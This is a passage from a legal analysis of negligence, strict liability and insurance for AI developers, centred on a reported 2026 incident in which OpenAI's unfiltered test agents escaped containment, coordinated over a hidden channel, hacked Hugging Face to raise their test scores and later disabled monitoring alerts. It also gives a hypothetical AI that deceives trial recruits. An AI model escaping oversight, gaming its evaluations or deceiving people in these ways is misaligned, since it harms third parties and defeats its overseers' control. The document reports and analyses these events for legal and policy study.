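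Unlike many victims of identity theft, a family can also usually identify the company, because a chat log records which chatbot wrote what, and when. The order to hand over logs in the stalking suit therefore matters for other cases too.

No one can tell from the chat log what the person would have done without the chatbot. In Setzer's case, the defense could have pointed to his diagnosis, his therapist's view that social media was to blame, and his parents' decision to take away his phone. Garcia could have pointed to the messages Setzer exchanged with the chatbot moments before his death. A California jury would have to decide whether the developer's negligence was a substantial factor in the death, and two juries could reasonably reach different answers on the same evidence.

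Conway ruled on causation only in connection with warnings. In Florida, plaintiffs who never read a product's warning label cannot win by arguing that the label was inadequate. The defendants wanted the failure-to-warn claim dismissed because Garcia had not alleged that she normally read such warnings. Conway held that, at that stage, it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, though Garcia would have had to prove this at trial.

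Developers will also argue that the user's own decision caused the death. Och expects courts to disagree. Some may treat a person's later conduct as an intervening cause, while others may consider it foreseeable, especially if the company gave poor warnings. A developer that releases a chatbot likely to encourage suicide would have as much trouble blaming the user's decision as a company that left its server room unlocked has blaming a burglar. But the plaintiff must first prove that the developer should have foreseen the danger and could have reduced it with reasonable care.

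Cases about killings are harder for plaintiffs because another person has chosen to harm someone who may never have used the chatbot. Och thinks causation may be the hardest element to prove in AI cases generally. A model's answers vary with the prompt and the context, and the developer may have updated or replaced the model before anyone sues. A plaintiff then needs the company's records to show which version was running and what safeguards it had.

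### A data-breach suit against OpenAI

OpenAI has also faced an ordinary data-breach suit, which ended without a ruling. In November 2025 criminals attacked Mixpanel, which held data about OpenAI's users. Consumers and businesses sued both companies in federal court in northern California, in *Woodard*. The law firm Alston & Bird describes two motions that followed. Mixpanel argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing and could not sue it for negligence because they were OpenAI's customers, not its own. OpenAI asked the judge to send each plaintiff to individual arbitration, as its terms of use required. The plaintiffs dropped the case before answering either motion.

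Arbitration, the obstacle raised by OpenAI's motion, could matter more in AI cases than it has in data-breach suits. An arbitrator's decision usually stays private and does not bind anyone else, so other developers would learn little about reasonable care even from a finding of negligence. Many victims of identity theft had no agreement with the company that lost their data, but almost everyone who uses a chatbot has accepted its terms. The families of minors may be able to avoid those terms, and Garcia disavowed any contract that her son had made with Character Technologies. People who never used the chatbot, such as the victims of a shooting, have usually not accepted any terms.

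## How would the Hugging Face break-in fare as a negligence case?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that work through tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Because OpenAI's own software broke in, Hugging Face would be the plaintiff in a negligence case, whereas the hacked company is usually the defendant in data-breach cases.

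OpenAI and METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each published a report on the incident on August 26. Most of the public detail comes from a lawsuit that draws on both reports, filed by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit. LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 joined the attack, looking for data that would improve their test scores (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI had run the tests without its classifiers, the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking.

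Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the timeline LASST alleges. The agents had reached the internet by May 26. On July 5 OpenAI shut down the internal tool they were misusing, and on July 7 it resumed the tests. The agents soon had a new message board, and they attacked Hugging Face on July 10 and 11.

### California's suit

State attorneys general reacted first. Fifteen of them, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama subpoenaed the company in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California did so at the end of September. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. This appears to be the first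 suit by a US state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, that for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations.

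The suit rests on two California statutes. One allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a clear road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The other statute, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating it by misleading the public with promises of close monitoring and secure test environments. The FTC's first security cases, against Eli Lilly and Microsoft, also concerned broken promises.

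Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is not seeking compensation for victims. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

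A state can bring such a case without meeting the conditions that ended many data-breach suits. Individuals sue over their own injuries, but the attorney general sues on behalf of the public under statutes that authorize it. The federal standing test does not apply in California's courts, and Bonta does not have to show that any particular person lost money, calculate each loss or certify a class. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Private plaintiffs who sued over what they had spent to protect themselves often lost.

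A public nuisance claim would also face obstacles. In 2017 a California appeals court held three paint companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to a drug company's opioid sales, partly because the company did not control its product after the sale. That objection would be weaker here because OpenAI controlled its own tests. OpenAI could still argue that a finished attack on one company does not interfere with the whole community. Bonta answers that similar attacks have since come to light, including some on foreign government databases, and that the danger continues.

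### Would the state's suit define reasonable care?

A nuisance case could define reasonable care only indirectly. In California, the judge in such a case decides whether the interference is substantial and whether the harm outweighs the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. This test resembles the Hand formula, but it weighs the whole activity, while negligence law usually looks for a particular precaution the defendant should have taken. A judge could find OpenAI's tests too dangerous without saying which safeguards would have made them acceptable.

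The order that followed a win would be more informative. An order that only required "adequate safeguards" when testing models would invite the objection that defeated the FTC in *LabMD*, that the order is too vague to follow, so a judge would have good reason to specify the safeguards, such as how to isolate the tests and who must respond to an alarm. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers could study it as privacy lawyers study FTC settlements. Judges rather than juries normally decide these claims, so a trial would also produce written reasons.

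The deception claim could succeed without any of this, because the judge would only have to compare OpenAI's statements with its practice. It may also account for most of the money at stake. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so counting 80 losses of control as 80 violations would give a maximum of $200,000. A count based on misleading statements to users could be far larger. OpenAI would then have more to gain from correcting its public claims than from improving its tests, although it could do both.

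Florida's attorney general raised the question of care more directly by suing OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. Negligence is one of the suit's ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September, Florida also asked for a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight.

### A private suit that seeks no damages

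LASST sued on September 29, before California did. It accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer crime law and asks the court to bar the company and the agents it builds from entering computer systems without authorization. Constantin cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by a system acting outside the developer's control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

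As a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show its own injury. It relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy.

The harder problem is that the computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, and OpenAI says it did not know about the attack while it was happening. According to the passages of METR's report that LASST cites, some of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If employees had written this, a court could often attribute their knowledge to the company, but courts have no settled rule for doing the same with software.

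LASST's lawyers point to AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove its case, and the company may still dispute foreseeability and causation.

### Duty and the economic loss rule

A negligence claim by Hugging Face would require a court to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. As far as public reports show, neither Hugging Face nor any of its users had sued OpenAI for negligence by early December. Suppose Hugging Face did sue, under California law.

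Duty would be easier to establish than in an ordinary data-breach suit. OpenAI could not blame a stranger's crime, because it built these agents, set their task and ran them on its own computers. Van der Merwe and colleagues used a very similar case, a worm escaping from a company's own tests, as an example of conduct that existing law already covers. Foreseeability also favors Hugging Face, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

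The economic loss rule would be a more serious threat. Much of Hugging Face's loss is probably financial, such as the cost of investigators, staff time and rebuilding systems. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected claims from businesses near Los Angeles that lost income when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. OpenAI would ask for the same result. Hugging Face could reply that the agents entered and interfered with its servers, whereas the gas company did not interfere with the businesses' property. It would still have to persuade the judge that corrupted software or data counts as damaged property, and courts disagree on that.

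On this point Hugging Face would be worse off than the UPMC employees, because Pennsylvania's supreme court allowed negligence claims for purely financial losses. The computer crime law that LASST invokes might fill the gap, since it lets the owner of a hacked system recover the cost of checking what an intruder altered. But the owner can recover only from someone who acted knowingly, so the law may not cover the conduct here. Negligence law doesn't require knowing conduct, but it may not cover the loss.

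### Was OpenAI careless?

Hugging Face could name several precautions, which would put it in a stronger position than Mark Walters, who proposed only that OpenAI keep ChatGPT off the market. One is to leave the classifiers on. OpenAI could answer that the burden of this precaution is the loss of the test, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if classifiers stop the model from hacking. A jury might accept this, particularly since developers run such tests partly to learn how dangerous a model is before releasing it.

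The argument does not excuse poor containment of the test. A developer that removes the filters has more reason to isolate the agents and watch them. A trial would probably focus on the two days in July. If LASST's dates are right, OpenAI knew of a problem serious enough to shut down a tool on July 5, then restarted the tests on July 7 in an environment that the agents escaped again. The bank in *Patco* lost on similar facts, because its software had flagged the suspicious payments and nobody acted. OpenAI might reply that it reasonably believed it had fixed the problem, and whether that defense succeeded would depend on what its engineers knew that week.

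Invented figures can illustrate how the Hand formula would apply to a longer shutdown. Suppose two more weeks of checks would have cost OpenAI $2 million and cut the chance of an attack on an outside company from 10% to 2%.

| What the jury counts | Average harm from an attack | Expected harm prevented | Was skipping the checks negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a company like Hugging Face | $10 million | $800,000 | No |
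| The same, plus a 1% chance that the agents hit a hospital network or bank instead and do $5 billion of damage | About $60 million | About $4.8 million | Yes |

The decision depends on a disaster that has not occurred. Including that disaster is fair because the formula concerns risks a company should have foreseen, and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears interference with power grids and hospital systems. But an expert would have to estimate the 1% with no history of such accidents, whereas data-breach plaintiffs have years of incidents to draw on.

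Pusateri's reply about "every major AI lab" could become a defense based on industry custom, and it has some support. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked another company. Meta attributed the incident to a "misconfiguration" by the outside firm running the test. SHOOTonline reported that Anthropic had also described models going beyond their instructions.

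These disclosures show that loss of control was common, but a defense based on custom requires evidence of what precautions other labs took and that OpenAI matched them. Citing the disclosures could also hurt OpenAI, because a reasonable lab should have foreseen a risk that every major lab has identified. Even if all of them had tested agents behind equally weak barriers, a jury could still find them all careless under Hand's opinion in *The T. J. Hooper*.

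Hugging Face would have better evidence of a breach of duty than plaintiffs in an ordinary data-breach suit, but it would have more difficulty establishing the standard of care. After *Capital One*, companies learned to use their lawyers to keep forensic findings confidential or to avoid written reports altogether, whereas OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate. Hugging Face could also cite the internal policies that Bonta says OpenAI broke. However, a plaintiff whose records were stolen can compare the defendant's security with the CIS Controls, while a jury asked how to contain hundreds of hacking agents would have to rely much more on competing experts.

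### The rule on later safety fixes

OpenAI has changed its practices since July. Boone reports that Pusateri listed stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents whose actions do not match the company's instructions or goals. A plaintiff would want to show the jury these changes and ask why OpenAI did not make them earlier.

Hugging Face generally could not use safety measures taken after the break-in to prove negligence, because Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code and Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence both bar that use. Without the rule, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would be treated as an admission of fault. A repair is also weak proof of earlier carelessness, since an accident can reveal a danger that a careful person could not have predicted.

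The protection has limits that matter here:

- It covers measures taken after the event. OpenAI shut down the misused tool on July 5, before the attack, so Hugging Face could use the shutdown to show what OpenAI knew.
- Hugging Face could use a later fix for another purpose. If OpenAI's witness testified that better monitoring was impossible in July, its lawyers could show that OpenAI introduced it in August.
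- Many courts apply the rule to the repair and not to an investigation of what went wrong, so the August reports might be admissible even though the changes that followed them were not.
- In California the rule does not apply to claims under strict product liability, as the state's supreme court held in 1974. Federal courts do apply it to claims over defective products.

In Bonta's nuisance case, OpenAI would want the judge to hear about the fixes, because an injunction is meant to remove a continuing danger and the company could argue that it has already done so. Bonta could point to OpenAI's October disclosure, which Boone also reports, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

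### Causation

Hugging Face's greatest advantage over an ordinary data-breach plaintiff would be in proving causation. Victims of identity theft have to infer from dates and matching data which company lost their information. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out this attack, and its logs record what they did. The preservation letter from the fifteen attorneys general makes it riskier for OpenAI to lose or delete those records.

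Hugging Face would still have to prove that reasonable care would have stopped the attack. The logs would help with this too, because they could show when the first signs appeared, how long the agents needed, and whether anyone monitoring them could have intervened. By LASST's account, the agents went from a first foothold to control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. A reviewer who read the alerts once a day might have been too late, so Hugging Face would do better to argue for an automatic stop, or for keeping the tests closed after July 5.

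OpenAI could not defend itself in a California court by claiming that its agents caused the harm autonomously, but it could argue that their behavior was unforeseeable. That argument would be difficult to make because the agents had already escaped from the same tests weeks earlier.

A better defense would be that Hugging Face was partly at fault. OpenAI has said that its agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, so if a jury found Hugging Face 20% at fault for a $10 million loss because it had carelessly left credentials exposed, the company would recover $8 million. It would be hard to blame anyone for the unknown vulnerability. The jury would therefore have to examine both companies' security, applying the established standard for protecting data and an unsettled one for containing AI agents.

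### Harm to the company and harm to its users

Hugging Face would have little trouble showing harm. The money it spent responding to the intrusion is an actual loss, like the banks' refunds after the Schnucks data breach. It could sue without certifying a class. Its claim would be stronger on harm than nearly all data-breach suits, though the economic loss rule might still bar it.

Users of the platform would have a weaker case than most victims of a data breach. In *Remijas*, the Seventh Circuit presumed that people who steal card numbers intend to use them. The agents were reportedly seeking data that would raise their test scores, so a judge could doubt that anyone plans to open credit accounts in users' names. In *Holmes*, the Fourth Circuit denied standing to people whose license numbers had not spread beyond the hackers. A user who spent an evening replacing passwords could claim that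 time as an injury, but courts that follow *Clapper* would reject the claim unless the underlying risk was serious.

Some users might have stronger claims. A company whose confidential model the agents had copied could claim a commercial loss, and a hospital researcher's private dataset might contain medical records. The Ninth Circuit's recent ruling in *Black* suggests that disclosing such records can be an injury even if nobody misuses them. In that case, though, other members of the health plan had received the records. If only software had opened the file, a judge would first have to decide whether that counted as someone seeing it.

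Hugging Face has the strongest claim but also has reasons not to sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said that his group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, for "structural reasons" that he did not explain. Hugging Face depends on AI developers to use its platform, and discovery would expose its own security. If it did seek compensation, a private settlement would suit both companies. Hugging Face would recover its costs without a public dispute over its credentials, and OpenAI would avoid a ruling on the events of July 5 to 7 that Bonta, LASST and any later victim could cite.

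## Could the threat of liability push frontier AI developers toward safety?

Even a developer that settles every lawsuit has a reason to be careful if it expects accidents to cost it money. That reason has been weak for companies that lose data, because many victims could not sue and a careful company could pay as much as a careless one. Legal scholars disagree about which rules would put more pressure on AI developers and whether that pressure would make AI safer.

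### A defense of negligence

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts should keep negligence and extend it, whereas most scholars who write about AI liability have wanted to replace it with something stricter. His main reason is that general-purpose models do so many things that nobody can list in advance how they might cause harm, and the duty to take reasonable care applies however the harm occurs. Product liability mostly covers goods that a company sells or distributes, so it would miss a model that escapes during internal tests, as one did at OpenAI, or one that is stolen because the developer guarded it badly.

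Ramakrishnan proposes two changes because he thinks existing negligence law would deny compensation to some people who deserve it. One would make carelessness easier to prove. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, or agrees with a psychotic man that his mother is plotting against him, and he kills her. Under the ordinary rules, the family must show what the developer did wrong, which may take expert witnesses and years of discovery. Ramakrishnan would let the family reach a jury by showing how the model behaved. The jury could then find the developer careless without further evidence, but would not have to.

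He calls this a behavioral malfunction doctrine. It extends an old rule, res ipsa loquitur, under which a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. A court could treat an AI's behavior as a malfunction if the same act by a person would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud. It could also ask whether the behavior violated clear public expectations of safety.

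The doctrine would remove the need for evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. The lack of such evidence defeated the customer in *Silverpop* and helped to defeat Mark Walters. It may be especially hard to get in AI cases, because many independent experts used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models. But the doctrine would not have helped most data-breach plaintiffs. Hackers also get into companies that take reasonable care, so a data breach is much weaker evidence of carelessness than a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide.

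Letting juries infer carelessness from a model's behavior would also do little to define reasonable care. A jury would not need to decide what the developer should have done differently, so other developers would learn which outcomes to avoid but not which precautions would be enough. Ramakrishnan accepts that plaintiffs who need less proof may investigate less, but replies that they would still look for evidence because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. Adam Raine's family, for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. Ramakrishnan also thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

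Ramakrishnan also proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to create and release agents whose conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Without that duty, if a carelessly tested sales agent defrauds a customer, the economic loss rule would probably defeat a negligence claim against the developer, because the customer has lost only money. A claim on behalf of a child traumatized by a chatbot's sexual messages may also fail, because courts allow claims for carelessly causing distress only in narrow circumstances.

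He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, although the loss was purely financial. A developer is more closely connected to its agent than a bank is to an employee, because it made the agent. Many developers have also promised governments that they would guard against such behavior. He deliberately keeps the duty narrow, because a general duty to avoid causing distress might have let users sue OpenAI when it withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025 and some of them grieved as if they had lost a friend.

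This duty could remove the biggest obstacle to a claim by Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. Tort law currently offers no remedy for this, he writes, but a court could provide one by taking the content of the duty from the federal computer crime statute. The duty would not help the banks that sued Schnucks or people whose data hackers stole, because human criminals caused those losses. It also could not relax the constitutional standing requirement for people who face only a risk of future harm.

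### The case for strict liability

The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), thinks negligence would excuse too much. Suppose a developer runs all the standard safety tests on a model, but its engineers know that the safeguards are unlikely to hold, and a criminal gets around them to run a huge internet scam. Weil expects the developer to escape liability because it took the usual precautions. In a traffic case, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts likewise to examine how a developer tested its model, but not whether it should have built or released the model at all.

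He would therefore apply strict liability to frontier AI development, as courts do to blasting with dynamite. Developers know more about their systems than any regulator or jury. If they had to pay for all the harm, they would have a reason to use that knowledge to prevent it, and might delay a release until safety techniques improved.

Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) also argues for strict liability, because even the people who build AI do not know what it can do. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other services, argues that advanced models create a risk to computer systems that no precaution can fully remove. He adds that strict liability would spare judges and juries from interpreting the latest research. He concedes that courts have traditionally limited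 the ultrahazardous category to risks of physical harm, and that hacking mostly causes financial losses. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a narrower model bill, which would make frontier AI developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, while much of the benefit goes to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, and he thinks virtually any court would reject that result.

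The liability rule would also affect which questions models answer. Suppose a developer is deciding how its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Under strict liability, the developer would pay whenever someone used an answer to hurt themselves but gain little when an answer helped someone. It would therefore do best to make the model refuse more often, even if the public would be better off with the information. Under negligence, it would pay only if providing the answer was unreasonable.

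Weil and the legal economist Steven Shavell would solve this problem by subsidizing useful AI. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reason to block that answer, since the company would get the money either way. He thinks the government would have to pay for particular abilities in particular circumstances, which would take more expertise than it is likely to have.

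Strict liability could instead apply only to exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan thinks that line would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to belong on the dangerous side, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software helps both attackers and the engineers who fix them. A judge would have to weigh the danger against the benefit, as judges already do in negligence cases. Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The latest edition of a widely used summary of tort law excludes activities in common usage from this kind of strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to have such models soon.

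These objections are strongest when a developer releases a model and someone else misuses it. They are weaker in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI was running its own agents. Making OpenAI pay for the damage would not have discouraged it from giving users useful answers.

Ramakrishnan also argues that courts in negligence cases can consider the decision to release a product. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. The AI rulings so far are inconclusive. Judge Cason declined to treat the release of ChatGPT as careless in itself, and Judge Conway did not have to decide whether releasing Character A.I. was careless.

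Weil's remaining argument is that causation is hard to prove under negligence. If a developer skipped a round of tests, the victim must show that the tests would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody can trace how a model arrived at its answer. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to connect the injury to the model. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules on causation once they see strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Judges seldom went that far in data-breach suits, but the main doubt in those suits was usually which company the data had come from. In an AI case, a chat log can settle which model was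 involved.

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the type of AI and harm, rather than a single rule.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Any liability rule can deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay. A company that could not pay the full damages a court might award is judgment-proof and has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

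Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $100 million would halve that chance. It would prevent $250 million of expected harm (0.05% of $500 billion), so omitting it would be negligent under the Hand formula. But the developer cannot lose more than the $50 billion it has. Under strict liability, the precaution would save it only $25 million on average (0.05% of $50 billion), so a company that cared only about money would decline it.

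Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company a better incentive. Under strict liability, a catastrophe ruins the company whether or not it took the precaution. Under negligence, a company that took the precaution would owe nothing, provided the court judged its conduct correctly. The precaution would then save the company $50 million (0.1% of $50 billion), twice as much as under strict liability. The same comparison for richer companies looks like this:

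| Company's worth | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it pay to take the $100 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million | No |
| $150 billion | $75 million | $150 million | Only under negligence |
| $300 billion | $150 million | $300 million | Yes |

Negligence works better for the company worth $150 billion, but neither rule is enough for the one worth $50 billion. The advantage of negligence also depends on whether courts can tell careful companies from careless ones. If the $150 billion company expected to lose more than two-thirds of such cases even after taking the precaution, negligence would not give it enough reason to take the precaution either. Careful defendants in data-breach suits could not count on courts to make that distinction.

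Some developers are rich enough to pay very large claims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered it extremely unlikely that $20 billion in damages would leave Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon unable to pay. Each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. AI startups had much less they could sell to cover damages, since most of their value lay in ideas and in employees who could leave.

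A company that already faces ruin may take more risks. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that had caused a disaster might rush to release a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive the lawsuits. He suggests that legislators consider making directors and officers personally liable if their company wrongfully caused a catastrophe without having hired independent experts to investigate its risks. The directors and officers could not pay $500 billion either, but the company's bankruptcy would no longer protect their own money.

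Weil recognizes that compensation cannot deter disasters of this size, and proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them. But the incident shows that the system deceives people against its makers' wishes, and a more capable system might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. The court would add punitive damages for the larger catastrophe the company had risked.

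The plan works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The developer in the example above imposes $500 million of expected harm (0.1% of $500 billion). If near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, the chance of one is 10%, and a court could make the developer bear the full risk by awarding $5 billion each time. If they are only ten times as common, the award would have to be $50 billion, which is everything the company has. Weil acknowledges this limit and would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs, if near misses turn out to be rare.

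The Constitution may also prevent very large punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. Courts can consider harm that the plaintiff narrowly escaped, but most people a catastrophe would have hurt would not be plaintiffs.

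Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued, is a small, real example of a defendant that ran out of money. Ramakrishnan notes that in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and four related ones. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes multiple suits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

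Unless the company has other money, it cannot repay everyone. A bankruptcy filing also pauses most lawsuits against the company, and a family that had won a large verdict would have to share what remained with other creditors. Having Google as a defendant in the *Garcia* suit was therefore valuable to the plaintiff, because Google could pay.

The lawsuits were only one cause of the bankruptcy. The company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability can ruin an AI developer, though it is good evidence that the company behind a widely used chatbot may have little money.

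### The incentive not to look

A developer that searches for dangers in its model may produce the best evidence against itself. If its tests show that the model can help hackers, a victim can use the results to prove causation. The results also show that the developer knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A developer can also cite its testing as proof of reasonable care, but he thinks this does not solve the problem.

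Makers of cars and toxic chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test their products and report defects. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable system for frontier AI. He considers secrecy especially harmful in frontier AI because the developers employ so many of the leading experts, and nobody yet understands some of the worst risks well.

Liability can even encourage developers to release models in a riskier way. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has logs that may connect the model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy in private, and victims may never learn which model the attackers used. Under strict liability, this gives the developer a reason to publish the weights and no legal reason not to. Under negligence, the developer must also consider that a jury might find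 the release careless.

Companies that lost data responded to the threat of liability by having lawyers control their investigations. OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face break-in, and within five weeks LASST had used the published reports in a lawsuit. Other developers may hesitate to be as open. The punitive damages Weil proposes could increase the temptation to hide incidents, because a developer would pay the most for those that revealed the greatest danger, and only if someone found out about them.

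Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could add extra damages when a developer has failed to discover or disclose an incident. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that developers need legal duties to investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt. His view has changed since 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that lawmakers should build on tort law and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks highly dangerous abilities are emerging.

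### What insurers might do

An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. Cyber insurers acted on that reason only to a limited extent, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to find prevention at least as hard. Many AI incidents need not be reported, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model. Few insurers employ people who could inspect a model, and those that tried to inspect one might lose customers to competitors that asked fewer questions.

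Insurers would also struggle to decide which safeguards to require, since AI specialists agree on little beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits. Because many businesses rely on the same few models, one failure could produce claims from all of them at once. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and may happen often enough to be counted. For many other AI risks, they predict that insurers will help customers avoid liability without making accidents less likely.

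The Institute for Law & AI published that prediction in October 2025 and a reply to it three months later. The reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), argues that insurers could correct several bad incentives. Developers are racing for a market that may be worth trillions of dollars. Each pays for its own safety research, but competitors can use much of what it learns. One company's disaster could also turn the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did with nuclear power, so each company benefits from the others' caution and would rather not pay for its own. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he finished the research before he joined.

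Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. Insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety. Trout thinks AI should be easier to assess than a reactor, because an insurer can pay experts to attack a working model at little cost. He adds that cyber insurers have begun scanning customers' systems continuously. However, Schwarcz and Wolff report that many still rely on questionnaires.

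Even crude insurance pricing could help. If an insurer charged according to how widely a company deployed its models, the company would pay more as it took on more risk. However, this would slow careful developers as much as careless ones.

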